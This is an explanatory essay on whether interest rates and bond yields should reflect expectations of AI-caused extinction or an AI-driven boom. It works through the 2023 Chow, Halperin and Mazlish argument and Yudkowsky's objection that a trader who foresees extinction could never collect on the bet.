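# Should interest rates reflect AI extinction risk? The objection that money is worthless if everyone is dead

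## The claim about interest rates and the objection to it

Long-term interest rates depend partly on what people expect of the future, so economists sometimes infer those expectations from the rates. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tried to do this for artificial intelligence in *AGI and the EMH*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human ability in all areas; EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, explained below.) They argued that if investors expected AI to transform the world within about thirty years, whether by making it enormously richer or by killing everyone, interest rates would be much higher than they were. A natural objection to the extinction part of this claim was that money is useless if everyone is dead, so the prospect of extinction should not affect any price.

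### Real interest rates and the bonds that reveal them

Someone who lends $100 for a year and gets back $105 has earned 5% in dollars, which is the nominal interest rate. If prices rose by 3% over the year, the $105 buys only about 2% more than the $100 did. That 2% is the real interest rate, the return after subtracting inflation. People save to buy things later, so the real rate should guide them.

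A real interest rate is the price of moving spending from one date to another, which borrowers pay and savers receive. When savers become less willing to lend, borrowers compete for less money and the rate rises until some savers return or some borrowers give up. When many people want to save and few want to borrow, the rate falls. It can fall below zero, and savers then in effect pay to carry their wealth into the future. A hedge-fund trader who commented on the post by Chow and colleagues similarly described the real rate as whatever rate balances saving and investment, and warned that expected growth is only one of the things that affect it.

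Long-term interest rates can be read from bond prices. A bond is a loan that its owner can resell. A government promises fixed payments on fixed dates to whoever holds the bond on those dates. Since the payments do not change, the return depends on the price the buyer pays. If a bond promises a single payment of $100 in thirty years, a buyer who pays $62 earns about 1.6% a year, and a buyer who pays $26 earns about 4.6%. That annual return at today's price is the bond's yield. For a bond with one payment, if V is today's price of one dollar due in h years, the yield is V^(−1/h) − 1. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) uses this formula to study bond markets around AI releases. Because a lower V means a higher yield, "yields rose" and "bond prices fell" describe the same event. Anyone who expects rates to rise can therefore bet on it by short selling, which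 means borrowing bonds, selling them, and buying them back later at a lower price. The same rise in yield lowers the price more when the bond has longer to run. A move from 1.6% to 4.6% takes the thirty-year bond from $62 to $26, but takes a $100 bond due in one year only from about $98 to $96.

An ordinary bond fixes its payments in dollars, so its yield reflects both the real rate and the inflation investors expect. Most research on real rates has tried to estimate expected inflation and subtract it, which is hard to do well over a thirty-year horizon. Inflation-linked bonds avoid the problem because their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is already close to a real rate. The United States has issued them only since 1997, Britain for somewhat longer, and many countries do not issue them at all.

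The yields on inflation-linked bonds are imperfect measures of real interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the working paper that grew out of the post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out that the yields include some compensation for uncertainty about future rates, that the bonds are harder to trade than ordinary government debt, and that some carry a guarantee against falling prices. They judge these distortions fairly small. The guarantee may deserve more attention here than it usually gets. American inflation-linked bonds repay at least the original principal even if consumer prices fall. As one commenter on the post noted, their quoted yield would therefore understate the real return if AI made goods so cheap that prices fell over the life of the bond. The British bonds have no such guarantee.

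### What the efficient market hypothesis adds

A bond yield reflects the price that buyers and sellers have agreed on. Treating it as a forecast worth taking seriously also requires the efficient market hypothesis, which says that an asset's price already reflects the public information about it, so nobody should expect to beat the market systematically. This is supposed to hold because traders want to make money. If a bond is too expensive given what is known, somebody can profit by selling it, and the selling pushes the price down until the opportunity is gone. Most people don't need to be well informed for this to work, as long as a few well-informed traders have enough money to move the price and expect to be paid.

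Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give the example of the economist Armen Alchian. After the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, he observed that the share price of lithium producers had jumped by 461%, while the share prices of producers of other candidate metals had barely changed. He correctly inferred that the bomb used lithium, which no public source had disclosed.

Under the efficient market hypothesis, a price can turn out badly wrong and still have been the best guess available at the time. The hypothesis is also hard to test, as Eugene Fama explained in 1970. Showing that a price is efficient or inefficient requires a theory of what the price should have been, so every test of the market also tests that theory. Inferring AI timelines from bond yields likewise requires a theory of how yields would respond if investors expected transformative AI, and confidence that investors would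 expect it if there were good reason to.

### The argument of January 2023

Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The argument considers two outcomes. "Aligned" AI, which does what people want, brings explosive growth (in the working paper, more than 30% a year for the world economy). "Unaligned" AI causes human extinction. Several commenters objected that AI might go wrong without killing everyone, or go well without multiplying the growth rate by ten. The authors replied that they chose this scenario because their readers took it seriously, and that the argument weakens as the expected change gets smaller.

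Either outcome, they say, would raise long-term real interest rates. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be very rich in twenty years, or if they expect extinction, since "no one will be around to use the savings". When people save less, there is less money to lend, so interest rates rise.

The main advantage of real interest rates over stock prices, the more obvious place to look, is that expecting either an AI boom or extinction should push rates up. A high share price for a chipmaker might reflect hopes of a boom, but fear of extinction would lower it. Even a boom has an ambiguous effect on shares, because future profits would be larger but higher interest rates would make each future dollar of profit worth less today. An investor who was certain that AI would arrive, but had no idea whether it would be a blessing or a catastrophe, would predict higher real rates but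 would not know what to predict for stocks.

Long-term interest rates were low. The yield on 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds was below zero as late as March 2022, averaged 0.7% over the year and ended it at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%, which means £100 lent for fifty years would return about £30 in 2021 purchasing power. A 100-year Austrian bond yielded less than 3% before adjusting for inflation. US long-term real rates rose by about two percentage points during 2022, but the authors thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes than changed expectations about AI.

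Chow and colleagues conclude that either investors are right and transformative AI is unlikely in the next thirty to fifty years, or investors are wrong, bonds are far too expensive, and anyone who knows better can borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates. They roughly estimated the size of the mistake if investors are wrong. Privately held US government bonds were worth about $17 trillion, and each percentage point rise in interest rates would lower their value by about 4%. A rise of three points, roughly what the model implied under one influential forecast of AI timelines, would cost bondholders some $2 trillion. A little over half of that loss would come from bonds with more than ten years to run, which gives the post's headline figure of $1 trillion "lying on the table". Chow and colleagues found it hard to believe that sharp investors would leave it there, and leaned towards long timelines,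 though they called their argument only one model among several that a forecaster should weigh. They were firmer about the shortest timelines, writing that investors were "decisively rejecting" the idea of transformative AI within ten years.

The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to use evidence and argument to do good, and on LessWrong, a related site that often discusses extinction risk from AI. Cowen shared it with a wider audience in the Marginal Revolution post *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?*, calling its three authors "favorite thinkers of mine". It had 124 comments on the Forum when a curator highlighted it, with the caveat that it "seems wrong or at least heavily disputable in important ways".

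A preliminary working paper followed in November 2023. It developed the theory further and added new evidence that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates. By January 2025, when Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) discussed the paper, its title had changed to say "real interest rates" instead of "asset pricing". Economists now cite a 2026 version. In a Brookings paper on the level of interest rates, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report its claim that rapid growth and existential risk would both raise long-term real rates. They present the claim as part of a debate that has reached Federal Reserve policymakers.

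### Two objections in one sentence

"Money is worthless if everyone is dead" contains two objections, and people who use it often shift from one to the other.

One objection, which we can call the worthless-payment objection, is about value. A thirty-year bond promises a payment thirty years from now. If humanity has died out by then, nobody will receive the payment or miss it. An investor deciding what to pay today has nothing to gain or lose in that future, so they may as well ignore it and consider only what the bond is worth in futures with survivors. On this reasoning, the prospect of extinction doesn't change today's price, and we can't infer from a low yield whether investors fear extinction.

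Both sides accept the objection's premise that money is worthless if everyone is dead. Andrews and Farboodi presume that human investors place no value on payouts after extinction, and the argument that interest rates should reflect extinction risk relies on the same idea to explain why people would stop saving. The two sides disagree about whether it follows that extinction risk has no effect on prices now.

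The other objection, the unpaid-trader objection, is about incentives. Prices reflect information because people who have it expect to make money by trading on it. A trader who has worked out that AI will kill everyone in 2035 can short bonds, but the bet makes money only if other investors come to agree, and rates rise, while there is still time to enjoy the winnings. If they never agree, the trader is proved right when nobody is left to pay or be paid. The curator of the post explained this with a betting market on whether humanity will be extinct by 2030. People who bet on survival collect if they are right, but people who bet on extinction never collect, so even someone certain of extinction has no reason to bet on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that AI is likely to kill everyone, pressed the objection at length in the comments, where he described the trader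 who is right as ending up "dead and not paid".

Both objections apply to the extinction half of the argument. In an economic boom, traders who bet correctly would be alive to collect their profits, although some commenters doubted that the money would matter much to people about to become rich anyway.

Two imaginary cases show how different the objections are. Suppose first that every government announced tomorrow that humanity would end in ten years, and everybody believed it. The worthless-payment objection implies that the yield on a thirty-year bond would not change. The unpaid-trader objection does not imply this, because it concerns people who know more than the market does, and after the announcement nobody would. Now suppose that there is no announcement, but fifty bond traders have found out on their own. The unpaid-trader objection implies that they would keep their knowledge to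 themselves and the yield would not change, even if an announcement would have raised it sharply.

The two objections also damage the 2023 argument differently. If the worthless-payment objection is sound, low rates carry no information about extinction, not even about whether ordinary savers expect it. If only the unpaid-trader objection is sound, low rates may still show that most savers do not expect to die soon. But it would not follow that extinction is probably not coming, because anyone who knew better had no reason to correct the price.

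An answer to one objection may therefore not answer the other. Even if frightened savers would drive rates up, a lone forecaster who became frightened early would not necessarily profit. But a bet on rising rates is no use to the forecaster if rates would not rise even once everyone agreed with the forecast.

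## Why expecting extinction would raise interest rates

Someone who lends $100 gives up $100 of spending today whether or not humanity survives, but the repayment is useful only if it does. The worthless-payment objection doesn't account for that initial cost. Chow and colleagues argue from this difference that if people expect money to become useless after some date, they will want to spend more of it before then, so borrowers will have to offer higher interest rates to get them to lend.

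### One dollar, now or later

An extra dollar does more for people when they are poor than when they are rich. Economists call the benefit of that extra dollar marginal utility. Consumption smoothing means shifting spending towards the times when marginal utility is highest. For example, a student who expects a good salary borrows, and a worker who expects a small pension saves.

Suppose a household spends c0 this year and plans to spend c1 next year. Saving one more dollar costs it the marginal utility of a dollar today, written u'(c0). If the household is alive next year, the dollar has grown to 1 + r, where r is the real interest rate, and brings a benefit of (1 + r)u'(c1). Two things shrink that benefit in advance. One is impatience, a factor β slightly below one. The other is s, the probability that humanity survives the year. The household has nothing to gain by saving more or less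 when the cost equals the expected benefit:

1 = βs(1 + r)E[u'(c1)/u'(c0)]

The E averages over the ways next year might turn out if there is a next year. This is the Euler equation. (Chow and colleagues write δ for s in their working paper and introduce it as the probability of death, but then use it as the probability of survival, which is the only reading that makes sense.)

The equation includes the survival probability, s, because money is worthless after extinction. This premise of the objection is the reason lenders demand more interest. If a dollar were worth as much to the dead as to the living, s would drop out and the interest rate would not depend on it.

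In the post's extreme example, humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year, income is the same in both years, and nobody is otherwise impatient. The equation reduces to 1 = 0.5(1 + r), so the interest rate is 100%, and someone who lends $10 wants $20 back. At any lower rate, people would rather borrow. At 0%, for instance, someone who borrows $10 expects to repay only $5.

If extinction comes before a $10 loan is repaid, the lender has given up what the $10 could have bought in the last year and received nothing in return. An investor who followed the worthless-payment objection would ignore that loss. They would consider only the future with survivors, where $10 is worth the same in both years, and lend at 0%. The arithmetic is the same as for a borrower with a 50% chance of defaulting, even though the loss from extinction is the dinner the lender went without the year before, not money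 missed afterward.

For longer periods it is easier to work with annual rates. The usual assumption is that marginal utility falls by about θ% when spending rises by 1%, so a high θ means a strong wish to smooth. The Euler equation then becomes, approximately,

r = ρ + m + θg

where ρ is impatience, m is annual extinction risk and g is the growth of consumption. Economists know this as the Ramsey rule, though Chow and colleagues include m in ρ and use a different letter for θ. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Each percentage point of annual extinction risk adds about one point. The working paper finds the same extinction effect in models where households cannot borrow freely and in models where young and old generations overlap.

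### How far a given fear would move prices

A bond that makes a single payment in thirty years is worth something only if humanity survives until then. A 10% chance of extinction before the payment therefore lowers the bond's price by 10%, if nothing else changes. Spread over thirty years, that loss raises the annual yield by only about 0.35 percentage points.

| Chance of extinction before repayment | Points added to a 30-year yield | Points added to a 10-year yield |
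|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 26 |

Even a widespread belief that extinction is a serious possibility can have only a small effect on long-term yields. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher who responded gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. If every investor put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10%, the long-term yield would rise by about a third of a percentage point. It rose by two points in 2022 alone, probably for unrelated reasons. A low long-term yield can therefore be evidence against a widespread belief that extinction is likely, but it is only weak evidence against a widespread belief that extinction is a serious possibility.

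A danger expected soon would show more clearly in the yields of shorter-term bonds, as the last column suggests. But those yields are harder to interpret. Until wages and prices adjust, a central bank can hold real rates well above or below the level savers and borrowers would otherwise settle on. Chow and colleagues therefore rely on long-term rates.

Extinction would wipe out shares as completely as bonds. In their appendix on share prices, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start from the rule that a share is worth its future profits discounted at the interest rate. If a dividend D grows at rate g forever, the price is D/(r − g), and substituting the Ramsey rule gives

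P = D/(ρ + m + (θ − 1)g)

Their comments under the post give a version without m, P = D/(ρ + (1 − θ)g), which has the wrong sign on the growth term. Their appendix accordingly claims that faster growth lowers share prices when θ is below one, but the correct algebra gives the opposite. The mistake does not change the effect of extinction risk, which lowers the price whatever θ is. If a share costs fifty times its dividend, the denominator is 0.02. An annual extinction risk of 1% raises it to 0.03, and the price falls by a third. The same risk lowers the price of a thirty-year bond by about 26%. The bond falls less because it has no payments after year thirty, when extinction is more likely to have happened.

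### What the 2023 model predicts

Chow and colleagues predicted an interest rate by putting a forecast of AI timelines into the Euler equation. They used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, smoothed into a 2% yearly chance of transformative AI until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. They assumed that transformative AI would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year, and that the economy would grow at 1.8% a year until it arrived. They set impatience at 1% and θ at 1.

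The model gives a real interest rate of 2.8% without transformative AI and a thirty-year rate of 5.9% with Cotra's timelines. The actual rate was 1.6%, so the model's rate was too high even without AI, which the paper attributes to the model's simplicity. The paper relies on the three-point difference between the model's two rates. Shorter timelines have a much larger effect, with a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 adding 13 percentage points.

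Raising the chance that AI is unaligned from 0 to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. At 100%, transformative AI always causes extinction, so the 6.3% can be calculated from the yearly chance that it arrives. Yearly chances of 2% for eight years, 3% for six and 4% for sixteen leave a 30-year survival probability of 0.98^8 × 0.97^6 × 0.96^16, or about 37%. A lender with only a 37% chance of being repaid needs a return about 3.4% a year higher, and compounding that with the original 2.8% gives 6.3%.

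The lower figure is so close because a boom makes savings nearly as useless as extinction does. After ten years of 30% growth, people in the model are more than eleven times richer than they would have been, and an extra dollar is worth less than a tenth as much to them. After extinction it is worth nothing, but that difference barely affects the price of a bond today. Most of the half-point gap comes from cases where AI arrives only a few years before the bond pays out, so survivors are not yet very rich.

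In this model, a rise in interest rates could therefore reflect either expected extinction or an expected economic boom. Share prices might help a little in distinguishing the two, since fear of extinction should raise real yields and lower share prices, but ordinary monetary tightening often does the same.

Even if the worthless-payment objection were right, it would change the model's prediction little. In the main scenario, transformative AI has a 63% chance of arriving within thirty years and a 15% chance of causing extinction if it does, which makes the chance of extinction 9.5%. That risk accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of the predicted 5.9% rate, so someone who fully accepted the objection would lower the prediction to about 5.6%. The objection matters much more for people who think AI will probably kill everyone, since for them most of the predicted rise comes from extinction.

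### Survivors can reverse the effect

The reply holds only if no one survives. If a catastrophe left people alive but poor, an extra dollar would be worth more to them than it is now, so people who fear such a catastrophe save more. This precautionary saving lowers interest rates.

The effect can be very large. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) counted sixty cases across 35 countries in which output per person fell by at least 15%, or a 1.7% chance per country per year. Adding that risk to his model cuts the expected real return on short-term government debt from 12.7% to 3.5%. Barro sets θ at 4, so a dollar is worth sixteen times as much to someone who has lost half their income.

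In the same model, extinction risk would act like extra impatience, so each percentage point of annual extinction risk would raise the return by one point. Each point of annual disaster risk lowers it by 5.3 points, so a perceived disaster risk about a fifth as large as the perceived extinction risk would cancel the increase. This ratio depends heavily on θ. With θ at 1, as in the 2023 post, a point of disaster risk would lower the return by only about 0.4 points.

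Chow and colleagues accept the distinction and limit their claim to events that kill everyone. But an investor frightened of AI may well fear mass unemployment, war or a seizure of power as much as extinction, and the post gives no reason to expect that investor to save less.

The economist Phil Trammell made a closely related point in a comment on the post. As people become richer, the value of an extra dollar to them can fall only to zero, but as they become poorer, it can rise without limit. Even a small chance of severe poverty can therefore outweigh a large chance of a boom. Investors care about their own prospects, so it would be enough for them to fear that AI might enrich only a handful of other people and leave them poor. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction within thirty years, which by itself would halve the price of a thirty-year bond. If θ is 1, a 5.6% chance of surviving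 on a tenth of one's expected spending would restore the original price. If θ is 2, a chance of about 0.5% would be enough.

Trammell concluded that interest rates alone cannot put any upper limit below 100% on the probability that investors give to explosive growth. The authors had tested a 20% chance that growth would stop for good by 2053, which reduced the predicted rise in rates from about three percentage points to 2.1. But Trammell pointed out that they had not tested an economic decline. One of them agreed that low rates were consistent with some chance of transformative AI and a smaller chance of a second dark age, but thought a dark age unlikely. This is the most serious problem with inferring from low rates that investors don't expect transformative AI, because rates could be low even if investors strongly expected it and none of them was mistaken or irrational.

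### Objections that spare the extinction half

Some objections weaken the argument that expecting an AI boom would raise interest rates, but not the argument that expecting extinction would. Growth raises rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable, and it might not. If AI produces valuable things that nobody can buy today, such as a longer lifespan, people may want to save money for them. Nicholas Decker, quoted by Marginal Revolution, argued that better goods could even make a future dollar worth more than a present one, so saving would be high and rates would fall as AGI approached.

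Concern for status has a similar effect. If people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's, a boom that enriches everyone equally won't make them feel richer, so they have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues concede both points in the working paper, but add that the prospect of extinction would still raise rates, because people can't benefit from new goods or status after they die.

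How much this matters depends on how far new goods keep up the value of money. In a comment on a later post, *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, Trammell judged that new goods have historically slowed the fall in marginal utility without reversing it. On that view, low rates are still some evidence against an expected boom. If new goods did cancel the growth effect entirely, extinction would be the only part of the original argument that still held. People who say "money is worthless if everyone is dead" usually assume the opposite.

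### Planning only for survival

A commenter on LessWrong objected by citing a principle from card games called "playing to your outs". A player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as if it will be an ace, because nothing they do matters otherwise. People facing extinction should likewise plan as if they will survive.

In the commenter's example, Alice and Bob agree that the Earth has a 50% chance of exploding tomorrow. Bob offers Alice $1 million today for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow. She has only a 50% chance of having to give up the home, so she gains $250,000 on average. But if she counts only what she has left afterwards, she loses $500,000 if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't, an average loss of $250,000. The commenter found the second calculation more natural, and doubted that spending the money on one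 enormous party today could be worth so much to her.

The principle works in cards because only the result of the game counts, but people also care about the time before the end. This is harder to see in Alice's case because she has only one day, and the last few hundred thousand dollars anyone spends in a day bring very little pleasure. The Euler equation accounts for this, since marginal utility, u'(c0), falls as she spends more.

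The answer changes if people have a few years to spend the money. Another commenter imagined that Alice has $5 million to last fifty years, that savings earn no interest, and that the world has a 50% chance of ending in five years. Her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that, instead of a steady $100,000. She would keep to the steady plan only if money set aside for the later period doubled in value, the same 100% return as in the post's example.

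The commenter called the benefit of changing plans tiny because it raised Alice's expected utility only from 82.5 to 82.9. The benefit is larger than it looks in these units, since she would need to spend about 3% more every year under the steady plan to gain as much. Still, many people ignore a 3% improvement in their finances, so savers who sincerely expected a high chance of extinction might not change their plans. Rates would then rise less than the theory predicts, unless traders pushed them up to the predicted level.

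### When lenders withdraw too

Yudkowsky doubted that rates would necessarily rise even if everyone became certain in 2025 that the world would end in 2030. Borrowers might want large loans due after the end, but lenders would know the date too and might refuse to lend. He expected supply and demand to collapse, and did not trust economists to predict what would happen next.

The refusal to lend is consistent with the theory, which says that rates rise because people become less willing to lend. Somebody also has to own the bonds that already exist. If every owner wants to sell a bond that pays out after the end of the world, its price falls towards zero, so its yield rises. Trading might stop altogether for lack of buyers, but the prospect of extinction would still have affected the market.

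The fall in demand is a better objection. Companies borrow to build things that pay off later, and they would abandon any project that needed customers after 2030. Less borrowing pushes rates down. The working paper avoids this problem by assuming, for simplicity, that the path of consumption is fixed, so only the interest rate can adjust. The opposite extreme is to assume that people can freely turn investment into consumption and that the return on investment never changes. People would then respond to extinction risk by consuming more now and less later. In the Ramsey rule, g would fall by enough to offset the rise in m, and r would not change.

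Real economies are somewhere in between. A country can't turn its existing power stations into consumer goods, but it can stop building new ones and use the workers and materials to make things people can consume sooner. The yields in the table above are therefore closer to an upper estimate for extinction risk alone, and the actual rise would depend on how quickly an economy could shift from investment to consumption.

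## Whether anyone can profit from foreseeing extinction

If enough savers expected extinction and spent more because of it, interest rates would rise. But someone who foresaw extinction before others wouldn't necessarily be able to profit by betting on the rise. Yudkowsky separated these claims in the comments because he thought Chow and colleagues had blurred them. He accepts what he calls the "Personal Idea", that someone who knows the world will end in 2030 shouldn't bother saving for retirement. He rejects the "Market Idea", that the same person should bet on rising interest rates and expect a profit.

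### Why the trader might never be paid

Yudkowsky imagines that Omega, an infallible being from philosophers' thought experiments, tells one bond trader that everyone will die in 2030. The trader is now certain of it, but nobody else knows. Shorting bonds will make money over the next two years only if yields rise in that time, which depends on what other people come to believe, and Omega hasn't told the trader what that will be.

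The trader could still profit if others soon became alarmed and yields rose, but Yudkowsky thinks a sensible trader wouldn't expect this. Suppose that frightening news about AI reaches a tenth of professional bond traders, and a tenth of those hear the argument that AI will kill everyone. If they make the same bet, they will be dead if the argument is right, and embarrassed and out of a job if it is wrong. They therefore don't bet either, and the first trader, who can predict this, has no reason to expect yields to rise. Yudkowsky expects that even a week before extinction, the best-informed traders would take early holidays with their families instead of trading on what they know.

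This story rests on a general account of how forecasts get into prices. Traders bet on an event early because they expect to collect once nearly everyone agrees that it happened. Yudkowsky's example is a betting market on whether potassium causes weight loss. Nobody can settle a bet on the biological fact, so people can only bet on something observable, such as the result of a particular experiment. Bond prices likewise reflect what traders think other investors will believe in a few years. Low yields are therefore consistent with both survival and extinction, because in neither case will there be investors in 2030 who agree that AI has caused extinction.

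Yudkowsky allows that someone could profit from foreseeing extinction by asteroid, because people could agree in advance that it was coming. Whoever calculated its path first could short bonds, wait for others to check the calculation, and spend the winnings before the asteroid hit. With AI, he expects people to go on disagreeing until the end. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much warning there would be and how many people would believe it.

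### Waiting for others to agree

Under the heading "get rich or die trying", Chow and colleagues recommended betting that prices would change before extinction. One suggestion was to short a fund of long-term inflation-linked US bonds with a duration of twenty years, which means that each one-point rise in yields lowers the fund's price by about 20%. A three-point rise would therefore lower it by about 60%, although they acknowledge that this rule is accurate only for small changes. The price of a single payment due in twenty years falls by about 44% when its yield rises from 1.6% to 4.6%, which would still give a short seller a large profit. Commenters pointed out that shorting this fund cost 7% a year in borrowing fees, and warned that funds designed to deliver two or three times the daily return can lose money even when yields end up higher.

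The main reply to Yudkowsky, in the authors' summary of the discussion, was that the objection "proves too much". Anyone who bets against a wrong price needs the market to correct it eventually, so if that need were a good reason not to bet, nobody should ever bet against any price. The authors also denied that the idea was too obscure for investors. The fund manager Cathie Wood expected AGI within six to twelve years, and Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047.

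A bet can pay off even if other investors never agree with it. Someone who buys a share because the company is about to pay a large dividend will receive the dividend even if every other investor remains sceptical. Someone who bets that a company will go bankrupt can wait for the bankruptcy. Traders can usually rely on others to change their minds because an event like this will eventually settle the question. Extinction would settle the question too late for anyone to be paid, so a bet on it can pay off only if other investors change their minds beforehand.

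Yudkowsky, however, sets too high a standard when he requires nearly everyone to agree that they are about to die. Suppose investors came to believe there was a 25% chance of extinction within ten years and reduced their saving accordingly. A ten-year bond would lose about a quarter of its value, if nothing else changed. Anyone who had shorted the bond could take the profit with most of the decade left, and would probably survive the decade by those investors' estimate.

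The trader also doesn't need to be confident that alarm will spread. Suppose the yield on a twenty-year bond will either rise by three percentage points, earning the short seller 44% of the amount bet, or fall by one point, costing them 22%. The bet breaks even on average if the chance of a rise is one in three. One commenter preferred a 50% chance of ten moderately wealthy years to a bet with a 50% chance of two very rich years and a 50% chance of ten years of poverty. That is a good reason to bet less, but it doesn't rule out a small bet.

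### How much warning there would be

The bet fails if there is no time for opinions to change. In a fast takeoff, or "foom", AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful so quickly that markets have little or no chance to react. Chow and colleagues concede in the post that yields might then never rise before everyone died. They argue that refusing the bet for this reason requires believing both that takeoff will be fast and that traders are bad at seeing such things coming. Yudkowsky answered that he needed only modest doubts about traders. He thought markets had already been slow to react to Covid, even though traders who foresaw the pandemic made money.

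Another person who replied to Yudkowsky agreed that he would be right if the economy grew at its normal rate until a sudden end, but thought it more likely that AI would first speed up growth and cause visible dangers, such as terrorism or war, so that rates would rise while traders could still profit. Halperin took a similar view in a September 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. He said that no price would reflect AGI if ten people built it in a basement and told nobody, but he thought leaks were more likely. He cited research finding that shares in companies such as United Fruit rose before CIA-organised coups. His best guess was that rates would rise quite a bit before transformative AI arrived.

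This answers the objection only for a gradual transition. If growth or visible danger drives up yields, a trader who foresaw either can profit whether or not extinction follows. Low yields might then be evidence that investors don't expect a turbulent decade before powerful AI. They would not be evidence against an extinction that comes without such a decade, as the reply to Yudkowsky acknowledged.

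A few years of warning might not be enough either. The hedge-fund trader who commented on the post said interest-rate markets don't price in events more than one or two years ahead, even ones everyone knows are coming, such as the Y2K bug and contentious elections in Italy and France. Over a longer period, a pandemic or a war could ruin an otherwise successful bet on AI. He also thought the Federal Reserve would resist if speculation about an AI boom ten years away pushed rates high enough to damage the economy. It could cut its overnight rate and buy bonds with essentially unlimited money, and people who had bet on rising yields would lose.

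Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. Halperin accepted on the podcast that they are worse for trades that take longer to pay off. For example, four years before an American presidential election, betting markets often overstate the odds of people who have no chance of winning. Anyone who bet against them would have to tie up money for four years, and might be forced to close the bet at a loss if those odds rose temporarily. For this reason, Halperin finds bond markets most informative about very short AI timelines. But the payment problem is also worst for very short timelines, because a trader who expects extinction in three years has little time to be proved right and spend the money.

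Being right about one event also gives a trader little power over prices, and extinction would leave no later trades in which to use the winnings. According to one commenter, informed traders normally correct a market by winning repeatedly, which gives them more money to bet and attracts imitators. Transformative AI might allow only one or two rounds before the world became unrecognisable. Another commenter had made money in 2020 by betting that Donald Trump would not overturn the election result. Partisans had outweighed the informed bettors at first, and winning left the informed bettors with only slightly more money to correct the next mistake. Yudkowsky pointed out that some traders made fortunes from the 2008 financial crisis without moving the broader market in advance.

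A trader who correctly predicts growing alarm about AI must also predict how it will affect yields. Yudkowsky used Covid to illustrate the difficulty. Wei Dai, whom he credits with large profits, needed only one step of reasoning to buy options that would gain value if people noticed the pandemic and feared a fall in share prices. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had predicted the whole sequence of a crash, a delayed response by the Federal Reserve, an even steeper recovery and then high inflation. He thought betting on real interest rates required this harder kind of forecast. Frightened people might save more as a precaution, which could lower yields, so a trader who bet on higher yields could be right about the fear and still lose money.

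### Borrowing and never repaying

Someone who expects extinction might profit even if nobody else ever becomes alarmed, by borrowing money and never having to repay it. One of the authors made this argument by comparing extinction with a dividend. Suppose an investor knows that Google will pay a trillion-dollar dividend in 2030 and buys its shares cheaply. If others find out before then, the share price rises, and if they don't, the investor still receives the dividend. Someone who shorts bonds because the world will end in 2030 is supposedly protected in the same way. Either yields rise before then and the short sale makes money, or it serves as a cheap loan that never has to be repaid.

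Unlike a dividend, a short sale usually doesn't provide money to spend. If the borrowed bond sells for $62, the broker who lent it keeps the $62 as collateral, along with some of the seller's own money, in case the bond becomes more expensive to buy back. The collateral may earn interest, but the seller can't spend it. If yields fall, the broker asks for more collateral, and may close the bet at a loss if the seller can't provide it. A short seller who holds on until the world ends never has to buy back the bond, but also never gets to spend the $62 or the money added as collateral.

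An ordinary loan could solve this problem, because the borrower can spend the money immediately. One commenter suggested that if someone knew for certain that the world would be transformed in 2040, borrowing money due that year would guarantee a profit. Another replied that nobody offers unsecured loans for consumption or donations with most of the repayment due after more than fifteen years, because most people who wanted them would default. Some student loans come close, but they help only people who want to pay for an education.

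Homeowners can borrow for thirty years, but they have to start repaying at once. Someone who borrows $100,000 at 6% pays about $72,000 over the first ten years. If the world then ends, they have gained $28,000 of spending, before adjusting for inflation. That gain is small compared with what a successful trader expects to earn, and only people with a house to offer as collateral can get it.

Investors who already own long-term bonds can sell them and spend the proceeds, which is easier than borrowing because they don't have to persuade a lender or post collateral. Chow and colleagues suggest holding fewer bonds as an alternative to shorting them. A commenter who worked through the returns guessed that most investors who accepted the argument should cut bonds from about 30% of their portfolio to between zero and 10%, and should not short them.

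But the institutions that own many of these bonds have little reason or freedom to act on a belief in extinction. Commenters pointed out that hedge funds buy bonds because they expect the price to rise tomorrow or next year, so payments decades away matter little to them. Pension funds do care about those payments, but they have promised pensions to their members. One commenter thought it would be borderline illegal for a pension fund to stop planning for payments after 2045 because the world would probably have ended. A manager who believed this would also gain nothing personally by selling the fund's bonds. Banks and other large holders own government bonds partly because regulations require them to.

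### Spending sooner and giving sooner

Jakob, a commenter who had doubted that early traders could profit, expanded his argument in a separate Forum post in April 2023. He imagined a machine that pays out $100 the day after transformative AI arrives, when its owner will be either dead or too rich to care. Nobody would want to own it just before then, so nobody would pay for it a day earlier, except in the hope of finding a more foolish buyer. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date, so by his argument the machine is worth nothing today.

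A bet against bonds is different because it can pay out before AI arrives. Jakob accepted this, but argued that it is a bet on whether most consumers will recognise that AI is near and decide they need less savings, early enough for the winnings to be useful. He agreed with Chow and colleagues that rates would rise if consumers did this. He denied that a few well-informed investors could raise rates on their own, since the only sure way for them to benefit from their knowledge is to consume more.

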